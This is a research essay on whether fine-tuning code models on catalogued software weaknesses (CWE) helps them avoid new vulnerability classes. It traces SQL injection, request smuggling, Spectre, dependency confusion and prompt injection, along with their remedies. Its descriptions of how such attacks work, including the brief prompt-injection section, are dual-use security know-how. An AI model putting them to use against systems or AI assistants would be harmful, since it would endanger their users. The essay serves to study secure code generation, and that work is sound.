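# Does training on known software weaknesses teach models to avoid new classes of vulnerability?

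## Weakness catalogs, security training and two ways a model could learn from them

Large language models learn to program from public code, and much of it is insecure. A model trained on it can write a program that works but that an attacker can exploit. *Secure-Instruct* (Li, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) cites an early test in which about 40% of the snippets from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot contained vulnerabilities. Researchers and developers therefore give some models extra training in security. They take many of the examples from catalogs of known programming mistakes, mainly the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list that the nonprofit MITRE maintains.

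Such a list can only contain mistakes that somebody has already noticed, and researchers occasionally describe a new kind of flaw. Whether security training helps a model avoid new kinds of flaws depends on what the model learns from its examples. It might learn only to avoid the listed mistakes, or it might also learn something about what makes programs vulnerable, which would help it avoid flaws that nobody had yet described.

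### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and the catalog

CWE is a list of types of weakness. MITRE defines a weakness as an underlying condition in software, hardware or a service that can lead to vulnerabilities in many different products. A vulnerability is one exploitable case in one product, and it is recorded on a separate list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). For example, Heartbleed was a bug in the OpenSSL encryption library. The library used a length sent by another computer without checking it, read past the end of a buffer (a block of memory set aside for data) and returned whatever was there, which could include private keys. Heartbleed has its own CVE record. The type of mistake, reading outside a buffer, is listed as CWE-125, and MITRE's entry for it also includes cases in a web browser, in networking code for embedded devices and in the reference code for a security chip.

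Version 5.0 of the catalog, released on October 28, 2026, contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Its 1,477 entries also include groupings, which MITRE called categories until this release, and views, which are selections of entries for a particular purpose.

MITRE's *2025 key insights* lists four levels of abstraction for weaknesses, from most general to most specific: pillar, class, base and variant. A class describes a mistake in terms that apply to almost any language or technology. A base describes it in enough detail to determine how to detect and prevent it. A variant is specific to a certain type of product, usually one language or technology. MITRE advises people who classify real vulnerabilities to use bases and variants where they can. Training labels taken from these classifications will therefore tend to be bases and variants, many of which are closely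 related to other entries.

One short branch shows how close entries in the catalog can be. MITRE's *CWE-119* is a class that covers any program reading or writing memory outside the buffer it was meant to use. Two of its children are the bases CWE-125, out-of-bounds read, and CWE-787, out-of-bounds write, and MITRE's one-sentence descriptions of the two differ only in the verb. In an example for CWE-125, a function that fetches a value from an array checks that the requested position is below the array's length but not that it is zero or more, so a negative position reads memory in front of the array. In an example from MITRE's *CWE-787*, a program reserves room for three numbers and then stores four. A stray read can leak a secret key, while a stray write can let an attacker run code, but the basic precaution in both cases is to compare the position with both ends of the buffer before accessing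 the memory. A model that has learned to do this for reads has very little left to learn about writes, even though the catalog numbers them separately.

Weaknesses also occur together in the same few lines of code. Another of MITRE's examples for CWE-787 calls a function that returns −1 on error, fails to check for that value, and uses it as the amount of data to copy. The copying routine treats the negative number as a very large positive one and overruns the buffer. MITRE assigns five CWE numbers to this example, including unchecked return value (CWE-252) and out-of-bounds write (CWE-787). A researcher who trains a model on unchecked return values and keeps out-of-bounds writes for the test may therefore have already taught it the fix.

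To propose a new entry, a contributor fills in a web form with a description, related weaknesses and references, according to MITRE's *Contribute Weakness Content to CWE*. After internal processing, the CWE team puts the suggestion in a repository where partners can comment. Once the team has approved the idea, the contributor uses MITRE's *CWE Detailed Content Submission Form* to submit a summary of the mistake, its consequences and remedies, and "bad" and "good" versions of sample code. In the form, MITRE also recommends naming a parent weakness and several publicly reported vulnerabilities, with their CVE numbers.

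That recommendation fits the way the catalog grew, because MITRE's *About CWE* describes the project as drawing on real vulnerabilities from the CVE List. Usually people find flaws in products, see what the flaws have in common, and then write the entry. A real case is not strictly required, so an entry can occasionally come before any known attack, but someone must already understand the weakness. A working group of 26 people developed CWE-1461, new in version 5.0, after specialists identified a gap in the catalog's coverage. The entry concerns hardware designs that behave one way in simulation and another way once synthesized into a circuit.

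### From catalog entry to training example

Security training is usually fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The natural data for this are pairs of programs that do the same job, one with a flaw and one with the flaw repaired. Training makes the model more likely to produce the repaired version, and some methods also penalize the flawed one.

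Real pairs come from the history of open-source projects, which records the code before and after a developer's correction, but they are scarce. According to Li and colleagues, SafeCoder, an earlier training method, started from 145 million commits (recorded changes to code) and ended with 465 usable examples covering 23 CWEs. The examples were unevenly spread, with 71 for cross-site scripting, a common flaw in web pages, and one for CWE-732, which concerns wrong permissions on important files and other resources.

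Secure-Instruct gets around the shortage by having language models write the examples. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet MITRE's descriptions and code samples for 44 CWE entries and prompted them to write vulnerable programs. Two static analyzers, CodeQL and SonarQube, which search code for known flaws without running it, then checked the 1,560 programs. Both reported the flaw in only 475. The language models wrote five repairs for each of those, and a second check by the analyzers left 856 pairs of flawed and repaired programs. These pairs covered 25 of the CWE entries, and the other 19 had none. For a second dataset, the language models wrote 15,600 secure programs directly from the catalog entries, without flawed versions, and these covered all 44.

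The analyzers therefore determine what counts as a training example, and often what counts as success too. According to MITRE, an analyzer typically builds a model of how data moves through a program and looks for risky patterns that connect a "source", where input comes in, with a "sink", where that input reaches something it could harm. Somebody has to specify these patterns beforehand. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, a program counts as secure if CodeQL finds nothing wrong with it. If nobody has described a flaw, there will usually be no pattern for it, and CodeQL would pass safe and unsafe programs alike.

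Li and colleagues report that this benchmark has no overlap with their training data, but they mean overlap between pieces of code. They removed duplicate snippets and left out test scenarios derived from MITRE's own examples, yet the benchmark and the larger training set each cover 44 CWEs. Training raised the share of secure programs by an average of 28.5% over the original models. This gain is useful in practice, but a model could have achieved it by learning only the listed patterns.

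### Two things a model might learn

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on SQL injection. SQL is the standard language for querying databases, and the flaw arises when a program builds a query by pasting a user's text into it. A user who types the right punctuation can then change what the query does. MITRE calls the flaw "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command", which describes the mistake. The usual remedy is to parameterize the query. The program sends the command with a placeholder and sends the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as part of the command. After enough training pairs, the model parameterizes SQL reliably. It then has to write a program for a database whose query language did not appear in its security training.

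What the model does next depends on whether it learned pattern matching or transferable security judgment. Pattern matching means choosing or flagging code because it resembles training examples, without working out what an attacker could do. Transferable security judgment means avoiding or recognizing a flaw by working out which assumption an attacker could break, even in unfamiliar cases. In SQL injection, that assumption is that the user's text will be treated only as text. Both lead to the same safe program on an ordinary SQL task, so researchers need other tasks to tell them apart.

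| Task | Prediction from pattern matching | Prediction from transferable judgment |
|---|---|---|
| SQL query that includes a user's text | Parameterized query | Parameterized query |
| SQL query pasted together from fixed strings only | False alarm or needless rewrite, because the code resembles the flawed examples | No alarm, because an attacker controls none of the text |
| New query language with its own way of passing values separately | Pasted text, or an SQL-style call that the language lacks | The new language's own mechanism |
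| New query language with no such mechanism | Pasted text, perhaps with SQL escaping that has no effect there | Strict limits on the input, or a warning that the design is unsafe |

The harmless query made of fixed strings matters as much as the unfamiliar languages. A model that flagged every pasted string as unsafe would appear to generalize to the new database, and only a harmless query that looks similar would reveal the error. Overcaution can also break generated code. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes a task in which a program stores user-supplied values for the header of a web response. With general weakness descriptions in its prompt, Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote code that blocked the characters an attacker needs but also rejected ordinary lists of preferred languages, which the program was supposed to accept. Four of its five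 attempts were secure but failed for this reason.

Pattern matching and judgment are best thought of as two ends of a range. A model could learn a rule that falls between them, such as keeping a user's text separate from any command that another program will interpret. A model that learned this rule from SQL examples would also avoid the same mistake in the new query language and in operating-system commands, where it is listed as CWE-78. This would be useful to developers, but the rule would cover only one family of flaws and would not help with others, such as memory errors.

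### How unfamiliar a test weakness is

Researchers usually test how far the learning extends with a held-out weakness, which they leave out of the security training and keep for the test. How much a good result proves depends on which weaknesses remained in the training set. If a model trains on out-of-bounds reads and then avoids out-of-bounds writes, it has gone beyond its exact examples. But the same bounds check prevents both errors, so a fairly shallow habit of checking bounds would be enough to produce this result.

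A held-out weakness from a distant branch is a harder test. For example, a model might train on memory errors and SQL injection and then be tested on CWE-732, incorrect permissions. Bounds checks and parameterized queries don't help there. The model has to consider who else can open a file the program creates, so a good result is harder to attribute to resemblance between the training and test weaknesses.

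Distance in the catalog is only a rough guide to how different two weaknesses are, because MITRE arranges the same weaknesses in more than one way. In the research view, the classic buffer overflow (CWE-120) is a child of CWE-787. In the simplified view for classifying published vulnerabilities, both are listed side by side under CWE-119. Version 5.0 adds an "Overlaps" relation for weaknesses that partly overlap, and MITRE can now also record how two related entries differ. To tell whether a test weakness was really distant from those in training, one has to check the code to see whether a repair from the training set would also have worked on the test.

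A novel class goes further than either kind of held-out weakness. It is a vulnerability class that nobody had publicly described when the developer collected the model's training data. A class can therefore be novel for one model but not for its successor. A new CWE number doesn't show that a class is novel. MITRE added 16 weaknesses in version 5.0, but practitioners may know about a weakness for years before MITRE adds it. A class without a CWE entry isn't necessarily novel either, because it may be public for some time before anybody proposes one.

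### What the model had already read

These tests are hard to interpret mainly because of the training that came before fine-tuning. Models are pretrained on an enormous amount of public text and code, which almost certainly includes the catalog. The entry for CWE-125 dates back to a July 2006 draft and now includes an explanation of the flaw, examples of bad code, a corrected version and a list of real cases, all on MITRE's public website. Most other entries have also been public for years, and textbooks, tutorials and security advisories cover much of the same material. In these studies, an "unseen" weakness is generally one that was absent from the few hundred or few thousand examples used in fine-tuning.

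This leaves two explanations for a good result. Suppose a model trained on memory errors then makes fewer mistakes with file permissions. It may have learned to consider what an attacker could do. Or it may have already learned about file permissions in pretraining, and fine-tuning may only have made it more likely to use its security knowledge when writing code. The second effect is real and useful, but it can only draw on what the model has already learned, which would not include a description of a novel class.

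Some indirect evidence suggests that models have learned more about weaknesses than their code shows. Al Mamun and Uddin built SecGent, a system in which a language model receives only a programming task and drafts an insecure solution, with a short note on what could make it insecure. The system then uses the draft to search 944 CWE records. For 89.1% of the weaknesses in a benchmark of 119 tasks, the right record was among the top five results, compared with 47.1% when the search used only the task description. Yet when four open-weight models wrote the programs directly, 29.2% of the working samples failed the security test.

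The gap is only suggestive. SecGent also reworded the catalog records and re-ranked the search results, so we cannot credit the draft with all of the improvement in search. Al Mamun and Uddin measured retrieval and code quality, so their figures do not show whether a model that wrote a particular insecure program could have named the flaw in it.

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning does not settle the matter either, because the comparison accounts for what the model did before fine-tuning but not for what it knew and did not use. Testing on a vulnerability class that became public only after the developer collected the pretraining data would avoid this problem, provided that no older text had explained the same idea under another name.

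## How new vulnerability classes appeared and what older knowledge foresaw

The proviso about older texts is hard to meet, because in most of the cases below someone had already described a close relative of the vulnerability class that researchers announced as new. The cases differ in how much a careful reader of the older material would still have had to work out. A model trained on listed weaknesses faces the same task when it meets a class missing from its examples.

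| Vulnerability class | First public description | CWE entry | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | December 25, 1998 | CWE-89, July 19, 2006 | 7 years 7 months |
| Format string flaws | About 1999 | CWE-134, July 19, 2006 | About 7 years |
| Cross-site scripting | February 2000 | CWE-79, July 2006 | 6 years 5 months |
| Unsafe deserialization | 2005 | CWE-502, July 19, 2006 | 7 to 18 months |
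| HTTP request smuggling | June 6, 2005 | CWE-444, July 19, 2006 | 13 months |
| Spectre and Meltdown | January 3, 2018 | CWE-1420, February 29, 2024 | 6 years 2 months |
| Prototype pollution | May 15, 2018 | CWE-1321, December 10, 2020 | 2 years 7 months |
| Dependency confusion | February 9, 2021 | CWE-427, July 19, 2006 | Entry came 14 years 7 months earlier |
| Prompt injection | September 12, 2022 | CWE-1427, November 19, 2024 | 2 years 2 months |

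The July 2006 entries all come from one early draft of the catalog, which MITRE compiled from existing lists, so the delay for the older classes mostly reflects the catalog's age. The later entries are more informative. MITRE published *CWE-1321*, *CWE-1427* and *CWE-1420* between three and just over five months after they were submitted, so most of the delay came before submission. The entry for Spectre and Meltdown took six years, although MITRE had already added a broader one in 2018, CWE-1037, on processor optimizations that remove or alter a security check. Even so, a developer who builds training examples from the catalog can miss a class for two years or more after blog posts and conference talks about it have entered the pretraining text.

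### Data treated as instructions

Six of the nine classes follow roughly the same pattern. A program takes data from outside and passes it to another component, which acts on part of the data as if the programmer had written it.

The earliest account of SQL injection that MITRE cites is *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998), an article in the hacker magazine Phrack. The flaw had no settled name yet, and just over a year later *How I hacked PacketStorm* (rain forest puppy, 2000) still used the term "SQL hacking". The flaw breaks the familiar assumption that a visitor's text will be treated only as text. CWE did not exist yet, but in November 1997 the CERT Coordination Center, an American clearinghouse for security incidents, had warned web programmers to clean visitors' text before passing it to a Unix command shell. To foresee SQL injection, someone who had read that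 advisory needed only to notice that a database also takes its commands as text.

CERT also published an early account of cross-site scripting, in February 2000. A site puts one visitor's text into a page that another visitor opens, and the second visitor's browser runs any script in the text as if it were the site's own. GCVE's *CWE 79*, a copy of the catalog entry, describes the same-origin policy, a browser defense that limits what a script from one site can reach on another. The attack gets past this defense because the browser treats everything a site sends as the site's own work. A reader who knew about shell commands could have expected trouble here, since text in a web page can also contain commands. It was less obvious that the victim would be another visitor, and a programmer who asked only what the text could do to the server would have found nothing wrong.

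In C, a function such as printf takes a template, called a format string, and some values. Directives in the template determine where each value goes. Some programmers passed a user's text as the template, assuming it contained only text to print. MITRE's *CWE-134* dates the flaw to about 1999, but Barton Miller and colleagues had come across a case of it in a 1990 study that fed random characters to Unix utilities to see which ones crashed. One crash in the C shell occurred because an error routine used typed text as a template. They reported the bug as a reliability problem. To recognize it as a security flaw, they also needed to know that a rarely used directive writes to memory, which might let an attacker take over the program instead of just crashing it.

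Developers could read about unsafe deserialization in MITRE's catalog of software weaknesses before most of the attacks appeared. Serialization turns a program's objects into bytes for storage or transmission, and deserialization rebuilds them. Programmers assumed that the bytes could only describe data, but in several languages they can also determine which code runs during deserialization. The catalog included the weakness by 2006 as *CWE-502*, which was taken from CLASP, a 2005 guide to secure development. The talks and articles on exploiting it that MITRE cites date from 2009 to 2016, and the security organization OWASP gave it its own category in its 2017 list of top web risks.

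But the warning may not have been enough. Even the entry's current description concerns programs that fail to ensure "that the resulting data will be valid", which suggests inspecting the object after rebuilding it, when hostile code may already have run. One of MITRE's examples is a Python program that checks the signature on a login token, but only after deserializing the token. A model that learned to add a check to such programs could easily make the same mistake, since the check must come before deserialization to prevent the attack.

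Prototype pollution exploits the way JavaScript objects inherit attributes from a shared object called a prototype. If a program lets users name the attribute to set, they can use special names to reach the prototype and affect every object that inherits from it. The programmer had assumed that setting an attribute on one object would not affect others. For prototype pollution, MITRE cites a paper that Olivier Arteau published in May 2018. The dates in CVE Find's *CWE-915 Detail* show that the parent entry, CWE-915, was already five years old by then. That entry covers programs that let users set attributes never meant for them, and its references discuss the problem in web frameworks such as Ruby on Rails. A careful reader would have restricted which attributes users can set. A strict list of permitted names would also have prevented prototype pollution, but a programmer who instead blocked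 obviously sensitive attributes, such as an administrator flag, would have needed to know about the special names.

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection on September 12, 2022, after Riley Goodside had posted examples. The attack exploits a developer's assumption that a language model will follow the developer's instructions and merely process text added from a user or a web page. MITRE made its entry for prompt injection a child of command injection (CWE-77), and anybody who understood command injection had good reason to expect the danger. The usual remedy for databases is to send the command and the value separately, but MITRE writes that with language models "there is often no way" to tell malicious text from legitimate instructions.

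Someone who had learned only that user text must be kept separate from instructions would have seen the problem in both of MITRE's examples but not known how to fix it. In the first, a program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries, and the fix is to accept only "CWE-" followed by a number. This works because the program never needed free text. In the second, a joke-telling assistant has a secret in its instructions, and the fix is to add an instruction never to reveal it. MITRE considers the risk much reduced but still recommends a design that keeps secrets out of the instructions altogether.

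GCVE's *CWE-1427* page listed only 19 published vulnerability records in the fall of 2026, almost two years after the entry appeared. That count understates how common the flaw is, because MITRE tells people who classify vulnerabilities that a different entry might fit when the text comes from a third party, for example in a web page that the model reads. Still, a training set built from records labeled CWE-1427 would be very small.

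### Components that read the same message differently

Large websites usually put a proxy or cache in front of the main server. Both machines read the same stream of bytes and must agree on where each request ends and the next begins. In request smuggling, an attacker writes a request that the two divide differently, so part of it reaches the server as a request that the proxy didn't recognize. Segal (2005) announced the discovery on a mailing list in *A new whitepaper by Watchfire*. Linhart, Klein and colleagues, in *HTTP request smuggling*, described it as causing two devices "to see different sets of requests". The attack violates the assumption that every program handling a message interprets it the same way, and a reviewer who looks at each program alone may see nothing wrong.

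Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham had published this idea seven years earlier, in 1998, when they described how an attacker could hide traffic from an intrusion detection system, a device that watches a network for attacks. If the device and the computer it protects reassemble the same packets differently, the device reconstructs something harmless while the computer receives the attack. Anyone who had read their paper could have asked whether a web proxy and the server behind it might also interpret the same request differently. MITRE now classifies smuggling (*CWE-444*) under the more general weakness "Interpretation Conflict", which would fit both cases.

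Even after request smuggling had a name and a catalog entry, people paid it little attention for over a decade. PortSwigger's *HTTP Desync Attacks*, which James Kettle presented in 2019, describes smuggling as "mostly ignored for years" and attributes this to its reputation for difficulty and collateral damage. Klein (2020), one of the discoverers, also saw little follow-up after 2005 and reported new variants in *HTTP Request Smuggling In 2020*. Kettle's *Browser-Powered Desync Attacks* later extended the attack to sites with a single server. MITRE broadened its entry in June 2022 to cover responses as well as requests, although the entry cites a description of response smuggling from 2011. The people concerned understood the principle throughout but lacked safe tools and an incentive to look.

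It is harder to say whether older knowledge foresaw dependency confusion. Programmers fetch libraries by name from public registries, and many companies also keep a private registry for their own packages. In February 2021 Alex Birsan showed that some companies' tools searched the public registry first. If a stranger published a package there under the name of an internal one, the tools downloaded and ran the stranger's code. The companies had assumed that an internal name could refer only to an internal package. Microsoft's notice, reproduced in Vulners' *MS:CVE-2021-24105*, lists package managers for Python, .NET, Java and JavaScript as affected.

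MITRE added the term "dependency confusion" to an existing entry, *CWE-427*, which covers programs that search several places for something they need when an attacker can write to one of those places. The entry's references show that the same idea had come up repeatedly. In September 2000 Georgi Guninski reported that opening a Microsoft Office document could run an attacker's program. In August 2010 the problem attracted wide attention as "DLL preloading", in which Windows programs load a library from a folder that an attacker can write to. Of the nine classes, this is the one that a reader of the catalog was best placed to foresee. The reader only had to think of a package registry as one more place on a search path, though major technology companies had not done so.

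Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and an attacker can publish a harmful package under such a name. Bar Lanyado described the danger in 2023, and Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" for it in April 2025. The attack exploits the assumption that a plausible name in generated code belongs to a real and reputable package. Attackers had long registered misspellings of popular package names, so the principle was familiar, but nobody could have foreseen this source of wrong names before programmers began to rely on language models. The date of a vulnerability's name is a poor guide to its novelty, because training data that ended in 2024 could include descriptions of slopsquatting without the word itself.

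### Failures of the platform itself

To save time, a processor often predicts how a pending decision will turn out and continues working. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results. The discarded work still changes which data the processor keeps in its cache, a small fast memory, and a program can detect the change by timing its own memory accesses. Programmers and many chip designers had assumed that discarded work left nothing a program could observe. On January 3, 2018, researchers disclosed two families of attack that exploit these cache changes. Meltdown let an ordinary program read memory reserved for the operating system, while Spectre caused a victim program to leak its own secret data.

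The main example in MITRE's CWE-1420 is a program that compares a position with the length of an array before reading from the array. This check prevents out-of-bounds reads (CWE-125), but MITRE labels the code "bad" because a processor that guesses the outcome of the comparison may perform the read before the comparison is settled. A model trained on pairs of vulnerable and corrected code for CWE-125 would learn to write this code, which is correct by the standard of CWE-125. Whether it is also safe from CWE-1420 depends on the processor, on whether an attacker can influence the position, and on whether anyone can measure the cache afterward, none of which can be determined from the source text.

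Better judgment by programmers would have helped only a little. MITRE's highest-rated software remedy is to run mutually untrusted programs in separate processes. Special instructions can stop the processor from running ahead, but putting one after every instruction would make a program far slower. Most of the responsibility therefore falls on chip makers and developers of operating systems, compilers and browsers.

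Some of the necessary knowledge was old. Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that the time a computer takes over a cryptographic calculation can reveal the key, and the catalog has a general entry, CWE-203, for differences in behavior that reveal secrets. A reader of either could have asked whether the instructions a processor runs speculatively leave traces that do the same. In July 2017 Anders Fogh, who later co-wrote the Spectre paper, published a blog post about trying to read protected memory through speculative execution. The attempt failed, and he called it a negative result. He had the right suspicion about six months before the disclosure, but only experiments on real chips could settle whether the flaw existed.

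### Disagreements about the sorting

These three groups are not the only reasonable ones, and MITRE's own hierarchy groups the weaknesses differently. Its research view places format strings and the search-path entry that covers dependency confusion (CWE-427) under CWE-668, "Exposure of Resource to Wrong Sphere". SQL injection belongs to a branch for data queries, and deserialization to one for code that a program manages while running. Grouping by "data treated as instructions" would put SQL injection and format strings together, as does another scheme, Software Fault Patterns, which files both under "Tainted input to command". MITRE notes that CWE-427 fits its parent badly and suggests that a lack of research on classification might be the cause.

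This matters for held-out tests because dropping everything under CWE-668 to hold out format-string vulnerabilities would still leave SQL injection in the training set. A model could still learn from those examples that untrusted input should never reach a part of a program that executes commands.

Several of these placements are debatable. MITRE traces format string flaws to C functions that accept a variable number of arguments but cannot realistically determine how many they received, which could be called a failure of the platform. Prompt injection could be read the same way, because the developer relied on a separation that the model never provided. Segal's announcement attributes request smuggling to servers' failure to handle malformed requests properly, which conflicts with the idea that each component was correct by itself. Dependency confusion might belong with request smuggling,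 because the public and private registries each responded correctly to a name that meant different things in each.

Prototype pollution is perhaps the worst fit for the first group. The attacker supplies an attribute name and the program uses it as an attribute name, so no text turns into a command as it does in SQL injection. Calling this "data treated as instructions" makes the phrase broad enough to cover almost any input with unexpected effects. Without prototype pollution, format strings and prompt injection, the group shrinks from six members to three.

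### How much a few principles cover

Security engineers sometimes maintain that new classes are old mistakes in new places and that a short list of principles covers most of them. If that were true, a model could in theory learn the principles from cataloged examples and apply them to anything. The best-known list comes from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out eight design principles:

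- economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple
- fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule permits it
- complete mediation: check every access
- open design: do not depend on keeping the design secret
- separation of privilege: where possible, require two conditions instead of one
- least privilege: give each program only the rights it needs
- least common mechanism: share as little machinery as possible between users
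- psychological acceptability: make the protection easy to use correctly

Their paper fits the most surprising of the nine cases rather well. In explaining least common mechanism, Saltzer and Schroeder warned that every shared mechanism is a potential path for information between users. A processor cache shared by several programs is such a path, and Spectre and Meltdown used it 43 years later. The JavaScript prototype is also a shared mechanism. Complete mediation helps explain request smuggling, because the proxy checks one set of requests and the server carries out another.

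Fail-safe defaults would also have improved some of the remedies. One of MITRE's examples repairs prototype pollution by blocking three dangerous attribute names. Saltzer and Schroeder would have preferred a list of permitted names, which would also block dangerous names that nobody has thought of yet. MITRE agrees with them on SQL injection, describing lists of forbidden characters as "riddled with loopholes".

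However, none of the eight principles covers keeping data apart from instructions, which is the theme of the largest group here. Least privilege limits the damage of SQL injection, since a program that can only read one table cannot delete another, but the flaw remains. The 1975 list alone would have been little help in finding SQL injection, cross-site scripting or format string flaws.

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, fills much of that gap. Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and others developed it from about 2011. They treat the set of valid inputs to a program as a formal language, meaning a set of strings that follow a grammar. A program should confirm that an entire input belongs to the language before acting on any of it, and the language should be as simple as the job allows. The chatbot program that accepts only "CWE-" and a number follows this advice. A similar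 check can also address SQL injection, by confirming that a finished query has the grammatical structure its programmer intended.

Preventing request smuggling requires that components handling the same message have parsers that accept the same inputs and interpret them in the same way. An algorithm can decide whether two descriptions of regular languages, the simplest formal languages, accept the same strings. Mathematicians have proved that no general algorithm can do this for context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures of any depth. LangSec researchers conclude that protocol designers should choose simple formats, because there is no general way to verify that two independent programs agree on complicated ones.

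This approach also misses several other cases. In dependency confusion, every component correctly parses a valid package name, but the name resolves to the wrong party's package. Attacks that exploit Spectre or an ordinary missing permission check also work with well-formed input. One of MITRE's SQL injection examples includes a the permission problem. A program fetches a message by its number, and the fix ensures that the input is numeric. If the system holds mail for several people, the program may still have to check that the reader is entitled to that message. LangSec accounts well for the danger of prompt injection, since natural language is about as permissive as an input format can be, but it offers no grammar that separates a request from a description of one.

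Saltzer and Schroeder together with LangSec account for eight of the nine classes, if we accept some generous readings, and dependency confusion fits only loosely under fail-safe defaults. This gives the claim some support, but the sample is small and consists of famous cases, mostly from the web. Classes with a simple explanation are probably more likely to become famous, so the proportion is weak evidence about less well-known weaknesses.

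A principle can also cover a vulnerability without predicting it. "Share as little machinery as possible" applies to caches, but it applies equally to disks, networks, memory and the processor itself, all of which engineers share for good reasons. Nothing in the principle pointed to the cache in particular, let alone the processor's guesses. Each of these discoveries combined a general principle with a specific fact about a mechanism: that database queries are text, that a printing directive writes to memory, that a package tool checks the public registry first. A model has probably read many such facts in pretraining. Security examples might teach it the principle, but it would still have to connect the two without being prompted.

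### Hindsight

Predecessors of new vulnerability classes are easier to see in the catalog today than they were at the time. CWE-427 dates from 2006, but MITRE added its account of dependency confusion, in which a package manager might check a public registry before a private one, after Birsan demonstrated the attack. To judge what people could have foreseen in 2020, we have to ignore that addition and ask whether the general description would have made them think of package registries.

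MITRE has also renamed entries in ways that change the lesson. Until January 2009, its title for SQL injection was a version of "Failure to Sanitize Data", which suggests removing dangerous characters. MITRE then changed it to "Failure to Preserve SQL Query Structure", which describes the cause and applies more readily to other languages. Half a year later it went back to a title about sanitizing, this time "special elements", and in 2010 it adopted the current wording about neutralizing them. Two models trained on descriptions from different years could learn different rules about the same weakness.

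Selection bias is a further problem, because we look for forerunners only of the classes that turned out to exist. Fogh's failed experiment is famous because others later succeeded, while similar suspicions that were never confirmed have mostly been forgotten. Without them, we cannot calculate how often a careful reader's suspicions would have been right. A reader who strictly applied the rule behind CWE-427 would have foreseen dependency confusion, but would also have distrusted every program that installs packages from a public registry, most of which worked without harm. A model with the same habit would raise false alarms on most of the code it reviewed.

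Warnings published before the attacks are better evidence, because nobody could have fitted them to the outcome. A few of these cases had such warnings. CLASP listed deserialization in 2005, before most of the known exploits, and Ptacek and Newsham described conflicting interpretations in 1998. Even these warnings were incomplete. For example, the advice on checking deserialized data was weak. But they show that people can sometimes describe a flaw's cause before others work out its consequences.

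### How developers and rule-based analyzers fared

There is little direct evidence about developers. A proper experiment would teach programmers a fixed list of weaknesses and then give them a task in which an unlisted one could occur. For the nine classes here, the evidence is mainly recollections and counts of attacks. Litchfield's *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages*, an early paper on SQL attacks, attributed the flaw's frequency to developers' poor understanding or "complete ignorance" of it. In eWeek's *Inoculating Yourself Against SQL Injection*, a columnist admitted writing such code and asked, "who knew at the time?" Both suggest that working programmers did not derive SQL injection from the earlier warnings about shell commands, even though the connection looks simple now. Neither source reports how many programmers did make it.

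SQL injection and cross-site scripting stayed common long after they were identified. In 2008, ten years after the Phrack article, attackers used a single SQL injection string against many different websites, according to MITRE. The Pwnie Awards, a satirical prize for security failures, put the reported total at more than half a million compromised sites. Cross-site scripting made up roughly 80% of the vulnerabilities that Symantec, a security company, had documented as of 2007, according to an archived Wikipedia article, *Cross-site scripting*. American authorities were still urging developers to eliminate SQL injection in March 2024. Specialists already knew these flaws well, so the figures reflect how slowly knowledge and good tools spread, not anyone's ability to recognize something new.

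Specialists who maintain a single piece of software can move much faster. Two months after request smuggling was announced, Nordstrom (2005), a developer of the web proxy Squid, told the project's mailing list in *Re: whitepaper on HTTP request smuggling* that the paper had prompted stricter handling of web traffic in recent versions of Squid. But he was working from the discoverers' published description.

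The situation is clearer for rule-based analyzers, because somebody has to write their rules in advance. A rule about a user's text flowing into a database call does not cover the same text flowing into a language model. Small changes can defeat the rules even within a familiar class. MITRE warns that an analyzer may miss SQL injection when a program reaches the database through custom functions or an outside library. The flaw and its cause are the same, and only the function's name is different.

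A good rule can be very effective once it exists. MITRE says that format string flaws are now rare because they are easy to discover, and it recommends compiling programs with high warning levels, which may expose them. This works well for format string flaws because they are often visible in a single line. It doesn't suit request smuggling, which arises between two programs, because an analyzer usually examines only one. Dependency confusion may leave no trace in the source code. For prompt injection, MITRE lists design review and tests with known attacks as detection methods, but not static analysis.

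When MITRE wrote CWE-1420, years after Spectre, publicly available static analyzers could detect only some transient execution weaknesses in software, the class that includes Spectre, and they also produced false alarms. One fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs, could find only the first variant of Spectre. MITRE adds that tools that check a processor for known weaknesses may be useless against unknown ones.

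Methods that do not begin with a list of known flaws have sometimes done better. Miller's random characters exposed a format string flaw in the C shell years before anyone had a rule for it. MITRE reports that hardware researchers found new weaknesses by systematically examining the conditions under which a processor discards its work, and that others detected leaks by fuzzing chips without knowing their internal design. These methods detect an effect, such as a crash or a leak, without requiring anyone to recognize its cause in the code. Someone still has to decide which effects to look for. The C shell crash was recorded as a reliability problem because the people who found it were looking for crashes.

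## Fine-tuning experiments tested on weaknesses left out of training

A language model learns from examples rather than handwritten rules, so security training might teach it more than the examples' CWE labels describe. Researchers at ETH Zurich ran the first direct tests of this. *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduced the SVEN training method, and *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) followed it with SafeCoder. SVEN seemed to help with several weaknesses left out of training. SafeCoder used more data and covered more weaknesses, but it mostly did not help with those left out.

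The models in these studies are old and small by late-2026 standards. SVEN's main experiments used versions of CodeGen with 350 million to 6.1 billion parameters. The middle-sized version solved 14% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of basic programming, on the first attempt. SafeCoder's six models had 1 to 7 billion parameters. A model that struggles to write a working program probably can't work out how an attacker might exploit it, so failures in these studies are weak evidence about current models.

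### Training on the changed tokens

Both methods learn from pairs of flawed and repaired programs taken from open-source projects. He and Vechev inspected the changes by hand, because many supposed security fixes also rearrange code or are unrelated to security. They kept 803 pairs covering nine CWEs. Four are weaknesses in handling outside input: SQL injection, operating-system command injection, cross-site scripting and path traversal (CWE-22), in which a file name supplied by a user leads outside the permitted folder. The other five are memory and arithmetic errors in C and C++, including out-of-bounds reads and writes. SafeCoder adds 465 automatically collected pairs, bringing the total to 1,268 pairs across 25 CWEs and six programming languages.

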